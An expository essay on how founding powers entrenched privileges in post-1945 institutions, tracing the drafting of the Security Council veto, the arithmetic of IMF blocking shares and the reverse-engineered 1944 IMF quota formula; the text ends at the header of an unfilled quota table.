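# How founding powers entrenched themselves in post-1945 international institutions

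## What a founding privilege is, and who wrote the rules between 1944 and 1971

International institutions are the organisations and treaties through which states make common rules and apply them to one another. Between 1944 and 1971 governments set up several that aimed at worldwide membership, and in each of them a few states wrote the rules and reserved privileges for themselves. Five countries hold permanent seats on the Security Council of the United Nations (UN), and any one of them can stop a decision. The United States has enough votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to block its largest decisions alone. In Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, one American company held most of the votes until 1973. That majority lasted less than nine years, whereas the Security Council veto has lasted more than eighty.

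A founding power is a state that helped write an institution's rules and holds a privilege under them that later members cannot get on the same terms. The privilege is entrenched if its holder can block its removal under the institution's own rules. If a state has more votes than any other member but cannot stop the next revision from taking them away, its privilege is not entrenched.

The Security Council deals with war and peace. It can impose sanctions or authorise military force, and its decisions bind every UN member. Its permanent members are China, France, Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States, and other states take turns in the remaining seats. The IMF and the World Bank came out of a conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. The IMF lends from a common pool to members that run short of foreign currency. Each member has a quota,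 a sum that sets its contribution to the pool, most of its votes and its normal access to loans. The World Bank lends for reconstruction and economic development.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that the material involved is not used in weapons. Its Statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), took effect on 29 July 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 5 March 1970, has no organisation of its own and relies on the IAEA for inspections. Under the treaty, a few nuclear-weapon States keep their arms and undertake to negotiate disarmament, and all other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Intelsat began in August 1964 as a joint venture whose members owned the satellites in proportion to what they paid.

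### Four forms of privilege

The simplest form of founding privilege is a right that a treaty gives to states by name. The UN Charter names the five permanent members of the Security Council and sets no criteria by which a sixth could qualify, however much its wealth, population or military strength grows. The seats have changed hands only by succession, as when the People's Republic of China took over the Republic of China's seat in 1971.

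A right can also depend on a criterion that its holders apply. Each year the outgoing Board of Governors of the IAEA, the agency's executive body, decides which members are the most advanced in nuclear technology, and those states receive designated seats without standing for election. In principle any country can qualify by building up its nuclear industry, but the states whose seats are at issue help decide who does. Egypt raised this problem during the drafting in 1956, arguing that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it, according to Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), a history of the Board based on the agency's archives.

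The NPT also uses a criterion, but one with a cutoff date. It defines a nuclear-weapon State as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This date closes the list as firmly as naming the states would. According to a timeline by ABC 17 News, China held its first test in October 1964 and India in May 1974, so China qualifies and India never can.

Weighted voting, in which some members have more votes than others, produces a third form. One member holds a large share of the votes, and important decisions require a majority so high that none can pass without that member. No article mentions this veto or names the country that holds it. The IMF is the standard case.

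The last form is a majority that its holder accepts as temporary. Intelsat started under interim agreements that gave each participant votes in proportion to its share of the costs. The American participant held 61% of the votes. The agreements, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required a report on permanent terms by 1 January 1969 and aimed to have those terms in force a year later. Because Article XV kept the interim terms in force until new ones replaced them, they had no expiry date. The definitive agreements took effect on 12 February 1973, three years after the target date.

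### The blocking-share rule

The veto that comes from weighted voting follows from simple arithmetic. Let *q* be the required majority, as a fraction of all votes, and let *s* be one member's share. If that member votes no and everyone else votes yes, the proposal collects 1 − *s*. It fails if 1 − *s* is smaller than *q*. So a member can block alone when

*s* > 1 − *q*.

A share of that size is a blocking share.

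In an invented example, five states run a canal together and divide 100 votes: A has 30, B has 25, C has 20, D has 15 and E has 10. Major decisions need 75 votes. If A alone objects, the other four have only 70 votes and the proposal fails, so A has a veto. If B alone objects, the others have exactly 75 and the proposal passes, so B is one vote short of a veto.

Now suppose the other states complain that A is too powerful, and A gives them four of its votes. A can still block a decision, because the others together hold only 74 votes. A founding power can therefore give up votes for years without losing its veto, as long as it keeps enough to block. Changing the required majority also changes who can block. With the original votes, no state has a veto if the required majority is 65, but A, B and C each have one if it is 85.

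The most important IMF decisions need 85% of the votes, so any share above 15% can block them. The United States has 16.49%. Japan has the next largest share, 6.14%, so no other country can block a decision alone, though a few large ones can do it together. Amending the IMF's founding treaty requires acceptance by three-fifths of the members, who must together hold 85% of the total votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017). The United States can therefore block any proposal to abolish its veto, so the veto is entrenched.

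A high voting threshold makes it easier for members to block decisions but harder for them to get decisions passed. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, measured this for the IMF's Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat. She used the Banzhaf index, which counts the possible coalitions that would win with a given member and lose without it, and expresses that count as a share of the total for all members. At a 50% threshold the United States scores 23.26%, well above its share of the votes. At 85% the United States, Japan, China and Germany each score 2.91%. Winning coalitions are so rare at that threshold, and their margins so small, that losing Germany's 5.31% of the votes would defeat almost any of them, just as losing the American share would.

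The index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, so it is a poor guide to what a determined objector can do. Germany needs allies to stop a proposal and the United States does not, yet their scores are equal. The figures do show how a higher threshold makes change harder. About half of all possible coalitions can carry a proposal at a threshold of 50%, but only 20.48% can at 60%, and the proportion keeps falling as the threshold rises. A state that wrote the rules and likes them as they are loses little by accepting a high threshold.

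### Who drafted the texts

The drafting groups were small, as the table shows. The Intelsat row lists the countries that already had a share in the annex when the 1964 agreement opened for signature, because that is the closest thing to a list of the negotiators.

| Text | Drafting group | States in the group | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF and World Bank Articles (1944) | United States and United Kingdom, with Canadian support | 2 or 3 | 44 delegations at Bretton Woods; 191 IMF members now |
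| UN Charter (1945) | United States, United Kingdom, Soviet Union, China | 4 | About 50 delegations at San Francisco; 193 members now |
| IAEA Statute (1956) | United States and seven others, then a working group that included the Soviet Union | 8, then 12 | 86 states at the founding conference; 180 members in late 2024 |
| Intelsat interim agreements (1964) | United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and 15 European states | 19 | 11 participants at the start; more than 80 by 1973 |
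| NPT (1968) | United States and Soviet Union | 2 | About 190 parties |

The membership figures for the IAEA and Intelsat come from the IAEA's *List of Member States* and SNAC's archival record *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*.

A small drafting group proves little by itself, since fifty governments cannot write a treaty together from scratch. How much the other governments could change the draft matters more, and the record on this varies. Raymond Mikesell, a US Treasury economist on the technical staff at Bretton Woods, thought the issues too complex for 44 delegations to negotiate. In *The Bretton Woods Debates*, Mikesell (1994) wrote that the committees there "presented a facade of democratic procedure", although the Americans and the British had largely settled the outcome beforehand. At a preparatory meeting of 17 countries in Atlantic City a month earlier, delegations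 had proposed some seventy amendments. Mikesell and his colleagues spent their time there writing memoranda on why the conference should reject them.

The IAEA's drafters consulted more widely. The United States sent its draft to 84 governments in 1955, and 40 replied. India, Brazil and Czechoslovakia sat in the working group of twelve, and Mayhew traces the regional grouping of Board seats largely to an Indian proposal. But when the full conference met in 1956, the twelve and their allies were reluctant to reopen what they now saw as a delicate balance. Intelsat limited everyone outside the original list, however many joined, to a combined starting share of no more than 17%.

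### The League of Nations and the case for unequal rules

The drafters of the 1940s had seen the League of Nations fail. The League, founded after the First World War, gave every state on its Council and in its Assembly a veto over nearly all decisions, and at its peak it had 58 members. Japan vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Manchuria in 1931 and then left. The United States, whose president had proposed the League, never joined, because the treaty won a majority in the Senate but not the required two-thirds. According to James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, wartime leaders concluded that the League had suffered from too many vetoes, the absence of the American economy and an inability to command a military response.

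The United States refused to join the League even though it would have had a veto there, like every other member. Its absence is therefore weak evidence for the common claim that great powers stay out of institutions that deny them a veto. Senate Republicans attacked Article X of the League's Covenant, which pledged members to defend one another's territory and seemed to bind them whether or not they had voted for a particular action. The precedent supports a narrower claim, that a powerful state will not join if others can commit its soldiers against its will. That is a reason to let such a state refuse, but it doesn't explain why smaller states should lose the same right. The drafters justified that by pointing to the League's other defect, paralysis.

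The general argument for unequal rules is that the states supplying most of the troops, money or technology will not contribute to a body in which the others can outvote them. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation at San Francisco, argued that the United States should keep a veto because it would furnish most of the resources and manpower. President Truman believed that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without the veto, and in July 1945 it approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. In 1956 Belgium, then a leading producer of uranium, made the same case for seats on the IAEA Board, arguing that there would be no agency without the producers. In Blomberg and Broz's model of the IMF, which Petróczy summarises, rich countries contribute more willingly if their votes rise with their contributions. The argument is strongest where the institution would collapse without the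 state in question, which is not true of every privileged state. James thinks the UN could not have come into being without vetoes for the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, but France and China owed theirs to the preferences of the other three.

The opposing principle is sovereign equality, under which states are equal in law whatever their size. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China had promised, in a declaration at Moscow in October 1943, an organisation based on the "sovereign equality of all peace-loving states", and delegates at San Francisco held them to the phrase. In the IAEA talks, Denmark warned of a new division of nations into unequal groups. India's delegate feared a "colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it, with a few industrial countries controlling the technology everyone else would need. The principle also reflects a practical worry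 that burdens shift over the decades while the rights they justified remain. Opponents could also accept the burden argument and use it to limit privileges. The Australian delegate Herbert Evatt accepted the veto over military action, since the great powers would do the fighting, but objected to letting one of them prevent a dispute from even being discussed. The smaller states won that narrower point in June 1945.

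## How the Security Council veto was agreed and how it works

When delegates from about fifty governments met in San Francisco in April 1945, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China had already agreed that each of them could stop the Security Council from using force. They had argued for most of the previous year over the narrower question of whether a great power could also vote on a dispute in which it was involved.

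### What the great powers settled in advance

In December 1943 the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, sent President Roosevelt a voting plan. Procedural questions would need a simple majority and most other subjects two-thirds. Disputes and the use of force would need either three-quarters or the unanimity of the four permanent members, and a state that was party to a dispute would have to abstain. Soviet officials rejected the duty to abstain. Political leaders in all four countries wanted a veto, and James insists that the quarrel was only about abstention, correcting a common account in which Stalin forced the veto on reluctant Americans. James Reston of the *New York Times* remarked in 1946 that the Soviet government and the American Senate both opposed weakening the veto, and that "no group of nations can withstand such a coalition". The Soviet and American governments differed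 over abstention because the United States, like Britain, could count on friends in the Council, whereas the Soviet Union had none in 1945.

The powers met from August to October 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, to draft the new organisation's rules. Roosevelt raised the voting deadlock with the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, and offered to write to Stalin about it. According to *Stettinius Diary*, Gromyko took the President's remarks well and left the decision about a letter to the Americans. On 13 September Gromyko rejected the compromise the staffs had drafted, and the proposals published in October had only a note in place of the voting rule.

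Roosevelt offered a new compromise on 5 December. A party to a dispute would abstain when the Council was trying to settle it peacefully, but could vote, and so veto, when the Council was considering sanctions or force. Stalin refused this too, in a letter of 27 December. Roosevelt himself had doubts about abstaining, and in January he told officials he worried about a dispute between the United States and, say, Mexico in which his country would have no vote.

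The three leaders took up the proposal at Yalta, in the Crimea, on 6 February 1945. The American minutes, Bohlen (1945), in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*, show how the compromise was meant to work. In Churchill's hypothetical example, China demanded the return of Hong Kong. Neither China nor Britain could vote on how to settle the dispute, so China would get a hearing, but Britain could veto any action against itself. Stalin replied that China would want a decision, not just a chance to express its opinion, and that Egypt would want the same over the Suez Canal. He also recalled that the League had expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939, during its war with Finland, and had turned world opinion against it. Churchill and Edward Stettinius, by then Secretary of State, answered that the organisation could never direct its power against a permanent member.

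Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted the proposal the next day. Bohlen (1945), in *Bohlen Collection*, records Molotov saying that Stettinius's account had made the issue clear. Roosevelt had told Stalin that the text had not changed significantly since December, so it was the Soviets who had conceded. Molotov then asked for UN membership for two or three Soviet republics, and the Americans and British agreed to support two, Ukraine and Byelorussia. The protocol in The National Archives' *Yalta Conference* sets out the voting rule and leaves the United States to consult China and France about it later.

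### San Francisco

The Yalta formula left the smaller states unsure what the veto covered. Debate in the responsible committee began on 17 May, and New Zealand asked the four sponsoring governments to explain. Only Britain's delegate replied, giving a personal opinion that a veto could not stop the Council from investigating a dispute. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable from the Australian delegation to its acting prime minister, sets out Herbert Evatt's case against a veto over mediation. He argued that, under the draft, a great power with no part in a dispute could prevent a peaceful settlement even if the ten other Council members and both disputants wanted it.

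The great powers replied that an investigation or a recommendation could start a chain of events that ended in enforcement, so a state that could not stop the early steps might find it hard to stop the last one. This is a serious argument, but it applies much better to a dispute that threatens relations among the great powers than to a border quarrel between two small states.

On 22 May the smaller states submitted a questionnaire, known as the 23 Questions. Molotov revealed a disagreement among the sponsors on 1 June, when he announced that a veto could stop even discussion. Truman's envoy in Moscow, Harry Hopkins, raised this with Stalin on 6 June, and Stalin called the issue insignificant and gave way. In their joint reply, published on 7 June, the four governments conceded that a veto could not stop discussion but otherwise upheld the formula.

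Evatt then proposed an amendment to remove the veto from conciliation and mediation. He expected to lose because an amendment needed two-thirds of the votes. In *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), he predicted that "under great pressure most countries will yield" and hope for improvement later. Chifley, Australia's acting prime minister, warned in *Chifley to Forde and Evatt* (1945) that a complete deadlock would cancel the gains Australia had made elsewhere in the Charter.

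Much of the pressure came from Senator Connally. He told the committee that delegates could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up a copy of the draft and threw the pieces on the table. On another occasion he said that the United States could make an alliance with Britain and the Soviet Union instead.

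The amendment failed in the early hours of 13 June by 10 votes to 20, with 15 abstentions and five delegations absent, according to another of Evatt's cables to Chifley (1945). In the May debate, fourteen countries had spoken in support of Australia's view and only nine, including the four sponsors, had opposed it. Belgium and Canada were among the fourteen, but both abstained in June. Evatt was not a neutral witness, and countries can speak more freely than they vote, but a swing of this size is good evidence that many governments voted against their own view of the merits. The committee then approved the whole voting formula by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba against and 15 abstentions.

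The opposition had also lost its most likely leader, France, which had signalled before the conference that it would not take a permanent seat and might have spoken for the smaller states. Stettinius pressed France to reconsider, and it accepted the seat after French officials came to see that a veto could keep the Council out of affairs France wanted to settle by itself, above all colonial ones. New Zealand's delegate said in a UN debate the following year that his country had accepted the Charter "under pressure" and would abide by it, according to the record held by the National Library of New Zealand.

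### Article 27, step by step

The Yalta formula became Article 27 of the Charter. Each Council member has one vote. In 1945 the Council had eleven members and a decision needed seven votes. Since 1965 it has had fifteen members, ten of them elected, and a decision needs nine. Any nine votes are enough on procedural matters, but on all other matters the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The hypothetical votes below show how the rule works.

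| Kind of decision | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 9 for; 6 against, including all five permanent members | Adopted |
| Other | 14 for; 1 permanent member against | Fails |
| Other | 9 for; all five permanent members abstain; 1 elected member against | Adopted |
| Other | 8 for; 7 abstentions | Fails, one vote short |

The last line shows that seven elected members can also block a decision if they act together. No single elected member can.

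Procedural matters include the Council's agenda, the time and place of its meetings and its rules of procedure. Number 19 of the 23 Questions asked who decides whether a matter is procedural. The sponsors replied that this would rarely be in doubt, but that if it were, the decision would itself be subject to the veto. A permanent member can therefore use a double veto, first on the motion to treat a proposal as procedural and then on the proposal itself. In 1946 the United States suggested that the Council list in its rules as many procedural decisions as it could agree on, as the National Library of New Zealand's record of that year's debate shows. The Soviet Union used the double veto in 1948 to stop an inquiry into the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. The double veto faded because a president of the Council can rule that a question is procedural, and the ruling stands unless the Council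 overturns it. In 1959 the president did so when the Soviet Union voted against sending a subcommittee to Laos. James finds no later vote on whether a matter is procedural.

**Concurring votes.** On a plain reading of Article 27, a decision needs affirmative votes from all five permanent members, and at least one commentator in 1946 assumed that an absence or abstention would defeat it. But according to a memorandum that circulated in the US State Department that April, a permanent member had to be present and register its disagreement to block a decision. Practice followed this second reading, and the UN's legal digest on the article has an annex of cases in which permanent members chose to abstain.

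The practice of not counting a permanent member's abstention or absence as a veto mattered most in 1950. The Soviet Union had been boycotting the Council since January because the Republic of China, by then confined to Taiwan, still held the Chinese seat. In June and July the Council passed its resolutions on the defence of South Korea without a Soviet vote. The Soviet delegate returned in August, and the Council could do nothing more on Korea. In 1971 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, rejected South Africa's objection that a resolution was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. It held that members had generally accepted that abstention does not count as a veto. Abstention lets a permanent member disapprove of a resolution without blocking it, which makes the veto less rigid than the Charter's wording. In December 1973 the Council adopted a resolution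 on a Middle East peace conference for which no permanent member voted.

A party to a dispute must abstain from Security Council decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, on peaceful settlement, but may vote on decisions under Chapter VII, on sanctions and force. A party can therefore avoid abstaining if the draft resolution invokes Chapter VII, or if it persuades the other members to call the matter a "situation" rather than a dispute. The Council also has no settled way to decide who is a party. Members argued over this early on, and the UN digest lists cases between 1946 and 1951 on Greece, on Syria and Lebanon, on the Corfu Channel and on Palestine. In the Palestine case, Egypt said that several members were parties because they had protested against its restrictions on Suez Canal shipping, but they voted anyway. Argentina is usually cited as the last member to observe the duty, when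 it abstained in 1960 over Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann from its territory. Russia vetoed a draft on the referendum in Crimea in 2014, and in February 2022 it vetoed one that deplored its invasion of Ukraine.

The safeguard that made the Yalta formula look fair has thus mostly disappeared, while the veto it was meant to limit remains in full.

### Admissions and the Secretary-General

At Yalta, Stettinius listed the decisions that would need every permanent member's agreement. Besides decisions about war, they included the admission, suspension and expulsion of members and the choice of the Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff. The General Assembly makes these membership and staffing decisions, but only on the Council's recommendation, so a permanent member can block them before the Assembly votes. It can also block its own expulsion, which addresses Stalin's complaint about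 the League.

During the UN's first decade, the Soviet Union used the veto many times to keep out states friendly to the West, and Western members denied Soviet allies the votes they needed to join. The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that the General Assembly could not admit a state without a recommendation from the Council. The deadlock ended in 1955 with a bargain that admitted sixteen states together. During those talks the Republic of China vetoed Mongolia, and the Soviet Union vetoed Japan, which joined a year later. In April 2024, the United States vetoed full membership for Palestine, although twelve Council members voted for it.

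Any permanent member can veto a candidate for Secretary-General. In 1981 China blocked a third term for Kurt Waldheim through sixteen rounds of voting, while the United States blocked his rival, Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania, and both men withdrew. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, which the other fourteen members supported. Today the Council first holds private straw polls, in which the permanent members use separate ballots that show whether a "discourage" vote would amount to a veto. A candidate who sees one usually withdraws, so no veto appears on the public record. António Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will be chosen by the same procedure. The office is supposed to serve all UN members, but the five permanent members have a strong influence over its character because a candidate who has offended any of them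 is unlikely to be chosen.

### Vetoes cast and vetoes threatened

The Soviet Union and Russia have together cast well over a hundred vetoes, the United States more than eighty, Britain about thirty, and France and China fewer. Totals vary because some lists leave out the votes on Secretaries-General. Nearly all of the vetoes before 1966 were Soviet, because the United States could usually find enough votes to defeat a proposal without using its veto. It lost that majority as decolonisation brought new members into the UN. The United States cast its first veto in 1970, over Southern Rhodesia, and for the next two decades cast more than any other member, often over Israel or southern Africa. Britain and France have not cast a veto since December 1989. Since 2007 China has cast vetoes only together with Russia.

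This history supports James's view of the bargaining in 1945. A government with reliable support in the Council does not need to use a veto, which is also why the Americans could be relaxed about abstention at that time.

Veto counts leave out cases in which the threat of a veto was enough to stop a resolution. In March 2003 France announced that it would vote against a resolution authorising war in Iraq. The United States, Britain and Spain then withdrew their draft and went to war without it. The legal scholar Jennifer Trahan, whose work James cites, argues that actual or threatened vetoes explain much of the Council's failure to respond to mass atrocities, including those in Rwanda, Darfur, Sri Lanka and Myanmar. Her claim is plausible but hard to measure, because when nobody submits a draft, an observer cannot easily tell whether potential sponsors feared a veto or lacked the will to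 act. Either explanation fits Rwanda in 1994. Counts can also overstate the veto's effect, since states sometimes force a vote on a draft they know will fail in order to embarrass the power that blocks it.

### How the seats passed to Beijing and Moscow

The Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members. Beijing and Moscow hold those seats because other governments treated each case as a question of who represented an existing member.

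The Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, but the defeated government, now based in Taiwan, kept China's seat for another 22 years. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly recognised the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative, by 76 votes to 35 with 17 abstentions. The United States could not veto the change because China was already a member, and only admitting a new member would have required a recommendation from the Council. The United States had tried to have the question treated as one requiring a two-thirds majority, but the Assembly narrowly rejected this.

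When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, eleven of the former republics, including Russia, supported Russia taking over its UN membership. On 24 December President Boris Yeltsin informed the Secretary-General that Russia was continuing that membership. No member objected, and Russia took the Soviet seat. This was more a political choice than the application of a rule. When Serbia and Montenegro claimed to continue Yugoslavia's membership in 1992, the Council and the Assembly told them to apply as a new state. Nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's debts made it convenient to treat Russia as the continuing member. James notes that the wars in Georgia and Ukraine have since revived the dispute over the succession.

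In both cases, a formal amendment would have raised the question of why this state, rather than India or Japan, should have the seat. Treating the change as a matter of representation avoided that question, and the number of vetoes stayed at five.

### Does the veto prevent war or exit?

Defenders of the veto argue that it keeps the UN from going to war against a great power. James quotes Thomas Weiss and Giovanna Küle, who are critical of the veto, as saying that such a war makes little sense if it leads to a third world war. Defenders also argue that the veto keeps the great powers in the UN, which the League of Nations failed to do with its own. No permanent member has ever left the UN.

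The fact that the five permanent members have stayed in the UN does not show that the veto keeps them there, because almost no other state has left either. Indonesia announced its withdrawal in 1965 and came back the following year. The Soviet boycott is better evidence that a veto gives its holder a strong reason to attend, since Moscow returned after seven months, once it saw what the Council could do in its absence.

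The claim about war is hard to test because nuclear weapons give the great powers a much more pressing reason to avoid fighting one another. Korea comes closest to a test. With the Soviet Union absent, the Council endorsed a war in which forces under the UN flag were soon fighting the army of the People's Republic of China. But Truman had ordered American air and naval forces into action before the Council recommended military help, so a Soviet veto would probably not have stopped the war, though it would have denied the intervention the UN's name. The veto also did not stop American, Soviet or Russian wars against weaker states.

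Even if both claims are right, they justify a veto only over measures against a permanent member, and perhaps over any use of force. They do not justify letting one state reject a Secretary-General, exclude an applicant or stop mediation between two other countries. Evatt's amendment would have left the veto over force untouched. James concludes that the Americans might have accepted a Council without a veto if decisions required large majorities and friendly states filled the seats, but that Soviet leaders in 1945 would not have.

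### What the General Assembly can do instead

The Assembly began by asking the permanent members for restraint. In the late 1940s a proposal that they use the veto only in cases under Chapter VII lost by 9 votes to 22, with 10 abstentions, according to the National Library of New Zealand's account of the session. China and the United States had supported the principle at the previous session, but they joined Britain and France in opposing this proposal because it went beyond what the permanent members had agreed.

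The Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950, which the United States sponsored, allows the General Assembly to take up a threat to peace when a veto prevents the Council from acting. The Assembly may then recommend collective measures, including armed force. If it is not in session, a majority of UN members or any nine members of the Council can call an emergency session, and no veto applies to that call. Delegates had agreed at San Francisco that convening a special session of the Assembly was a procedural matter, according to a 1946 paper in the State Department's files.

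In 1956, Britain and France became the first permanent members whose vetoes led to an emergency session of the General Assembly. They had vetoed ceasefire drafts after Israel, in collusion with them, attacked Egypt, and the Council called the session over their objections. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force, which entered with Egypt's consent, but American financial pressure did more than the vote to make Britain withdraw. In another emergency session, in March 2022, 141 states demanded that Russia leave Ukraine, but Russian forces stayed. The Assembly can only recommend, so it cannot oblige any member to impose sanctions, but it can make intervention legitimate for states that are willing to act and give a retreating government a way out.

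In April 2022, on Liechtenstein's initiative, the General Assembly adopted a rule requiring its president to convene a debate on any veto within ten working days. No state has to table a resolution or win a vote to get the debate, and the state that cast the veto is invited to speak first. That state is therefore now expected to explain its veto publicly, which matters to governments that care about their standing among other members, but the veto otherwise keeps its full effect.

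### The reform talks

The Council has changed size once, in 1965, when members added four elected seats and no permanent ones. The present talks on Council reform, known as the intergovernmental negotiations, rest on an Assembly decision of September 2008. On 28 July 2026 the Assembly carried them over to its next session, as it has every year, in a decision adopted without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Several Drafts, General Assembly Decides to Immediately Continue Negotiations*. India's delegate compared the talks to a soul that has passed through seventeen cycles of birth and death so far, with no liberation in sight.

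The plans differ mainly over whether to create new permanent seats. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan (the G4) want more permanent and elected seats, including permanent ones for themselves. The African Union wants at least two permanent seats for Africa, with veto power for as long as the veto exists, and in the 2025–26 session it submitted a detailed model for the first time. Uniting for Consensus, a group that includes Italy and Pakistan, opposes new permanent members and would add only elected seats. Regional rivalry explains part of this opposition, since Italy does not want Germany to gain a permanent seat and Pakistan does not want India to gain one. The Arab Group asked in July for a permanent Arab presence.

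The two diplomats who chair the talks suggested a compromise called "fixed regional seats", whose holders could stand for re-election either a set number of times or without limit. Few of those who want permanent seats liked it. According to the automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), India called it an attempt to upgrade the elected category, and found it ironic that a group opposed to the veto would consider giving a veto to states not yet identified. At the same meeting, Nigeria welcomed a change in the chairs' summary, which now describes the duty of a party to a dispute to abstain as binding. If the permanent members observed that duty, it would limit the veto without amending the Charter.

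Speaking for the G4, Japan counted 119 states that had backed adding both permanent and non-permanent seats during the session, and compared this with a majority of 97. An amendment to the Charter needs two-thirds of the members, which is 129, and ratification by all five permanent members. The G4 are ten states short of two-thirds, and states that support expansion in general may not support a particular list of new members. The talks have not yet produced a common text. The G4, India and the developing countries of the L69 group want to start negotiating on one, while Pakistan says that states must first agree on the substance. Russia warned against "presenting the desirable as possible". China supported more seats for developing countries and called the talks the only legitimate place to discuss reform. As long as the talks require general agreement before anyone drafts a text, no permanent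 member has to refuse ratification.

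## How the 1944 IMF quotas were fitted to a ranking chosen in advance

The UN Charter names the permanent members of the Security Council without giving a reason for the choice. The drafters of the IMF instead assigned each member a quota, and American officials told the other delegations at Bretton Woods that the quotas came from a scientific procedure. But Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who calculated them, had been given the most important results before he began. Fifty years later, he described in his memoir how he reached them.

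A member's quota determined its payments, its borrowing, most of its votes and its rank. The five members with the largest quotas each appointed a director to the Fund's executive board, and the others together elected seven.

### White's instructions

Harry Dexter White directed monetary research at the US Treasury and wrote the American plan for the Fund. His draft of April 1942 included a table of possible quotas that gave the United States $3.2 billion of a $5.2 billion total, Britain $635 million and the Soviet Union $164 million. Mikesell doubts that White wanted such a large American share, and thinks he lacked the data and formula needed to produce a smaller one. White had in mind $2.5 billion to $3 billion. The Treasury already held about that much in its Exchange Stabilization Fund, a by-product of the dollar's devaluation in 1934, and could contribute it without asking Congress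 for an appropriation.

In mid-April 1943 White called Mikesell to his office and asked him for a formula based on gold and dollar holdings, national income and foreign trade. He left the weights open but specified the results. The United States should get about $2.9 billion, Britain and its colonies about half of that, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less than the Soviet Union. The quotas should total about $10 billion. President Roosevelt and the Secretary of State had already agreed on this order for the four main wartime allies.

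Mikesell was surprised that White did not mention France, which economists usually ranked third among the Allied economies. White told him he did not care where France ranked. White wanted the formula in a couple of days, but Mikesell took four.

### The formula

Mikesell tried dozens of combinations of weights and trade figures before he settled on this one:

*Q* = (0.02*Y* + 0.05*R* + 0.10*M* + 0.10*V*) × (1 + *X*/*Y*)

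- *Q* is the country's calculated quota.
- *Y* is its national income in 1940.
- *R* is its holdings of gold and dollars.
- *M* is its average yearly imports from 1934 to 1938.
- *V* is the difference between its highest and lowest yearly exports in the same period.
- *X* is its average yearly exports in that period.

Income and reserves represented a country's ability to contribute, while imports and unstable exports represented its likely need to borrow. The last bracket raises the quotas of countries whose exports are large compared with their income. Mikesell added it at the end because it brought the results closer to White's targets.

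Mikesell describes this step loosely, listing four percentages and then writing that "these three" increase by the ratio of exports to income. In the formula printed in the IMF staff paper *Alternative Quota Formulas* (2001), the increase applies to all four terms. The paper gives the weight on imports as 0.010, a tenth of Mikesell's figure, but this must be a misprint, because it also reports that a revision in 1962–63 halved the original weights, and the revised weight on imports was 0.05.

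A hypothetical country has a national income of $10 billion, reserves of $500 million, imports of $800 million, an export variation of $300 million and exports of $1 billion. The terms for income, reserves, imports and export variation are $200 million, $25 million, $80 million and $30 million, which add up to $335 million. Exports are a tenth of income, so the last bracket raises this by a tenth, to a quota of $368.5 million. Income supplies most of the total, despite having the smallest weight, because it is so much larger than the other quantities. Each additional $1 billion of income adds a little under $20 million to the quota.

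### Where the estimates did the work

Only the United States and Britain had official figures for national income in 1943. For the rest of the 34 countries he covered, Mikesell worked from studies of consumption, wage rates, family spending and tax records, and assumed that countries at a similar stage of development had the same income per head. He admits to using "a certain amount of freedom" in these estimates to get the quotas White wanted.

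Mikesell estimated China's national income at $12 billion. Two per cent of that is $240 million, more than two-thirds of the $350 million that the formula gave China. He estimated Soviet national income at $32 billion, which yields $640 million, more than four-fifths of the Soviet Union's $763 million. The rest came from reserves, trade and the scaling, and the Soviet government did not publish its reserves either. The results for these two countries, whose places in the ranking were the hardest to justify from published statistics, therefore depended mostly on Mikesell's own estimates.

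Even with this freedom, he met only some of White's targets. The total, the American quota and the order of the four powers matched what White had asked for, but the Soviet quota, which was supposed to be just below Britain's, was less than three-fifths of it.

France did not fit the chosen ranking. White might not have cared about its rank, but France had to come below China if the four allies were to have the largest quotas. For the formula to produce that result, Mikesell would have had to put France's national income at less than half of Britain's, when the available evidence put it at two-thirds or more, with colonies included for both countries. French trade was also much larger than China's. Applied honestly, the formula would have given France $700 million to $800 million, at least twice China's quota and close to the Soviet one.

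India caused a similar difficulty. The income figure for India and Burma together was $12 billion, the same as Mikesell's estimate for China, and their combined quota came out slightly higher than China's. The British had supplied the income figure for India and Burma, so Mikesell could not conveniently change it.

### From the formula to the Final Act

Mikesell's first memorandum, dated 9 June 1943, dealt with the French problem by listing only eleven countries and leaving France out. By January 1944 the Treasury had lengthened the list and raised China's quota from $350 million to $600 million, a change Mikesell calls arbitrary. It gave France $500 million, well below what the formula implied.

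The table tracks the main figures in millions of dollars. A dash marks a figure Mikesell does not report. The Final Act was the document the delegations signed at the end of the conference.

| Country | White's request, April 1943 | Formula, 1943 | Treasury list, January 1944 | Unofficial list, July 1944 | Final Act, July 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
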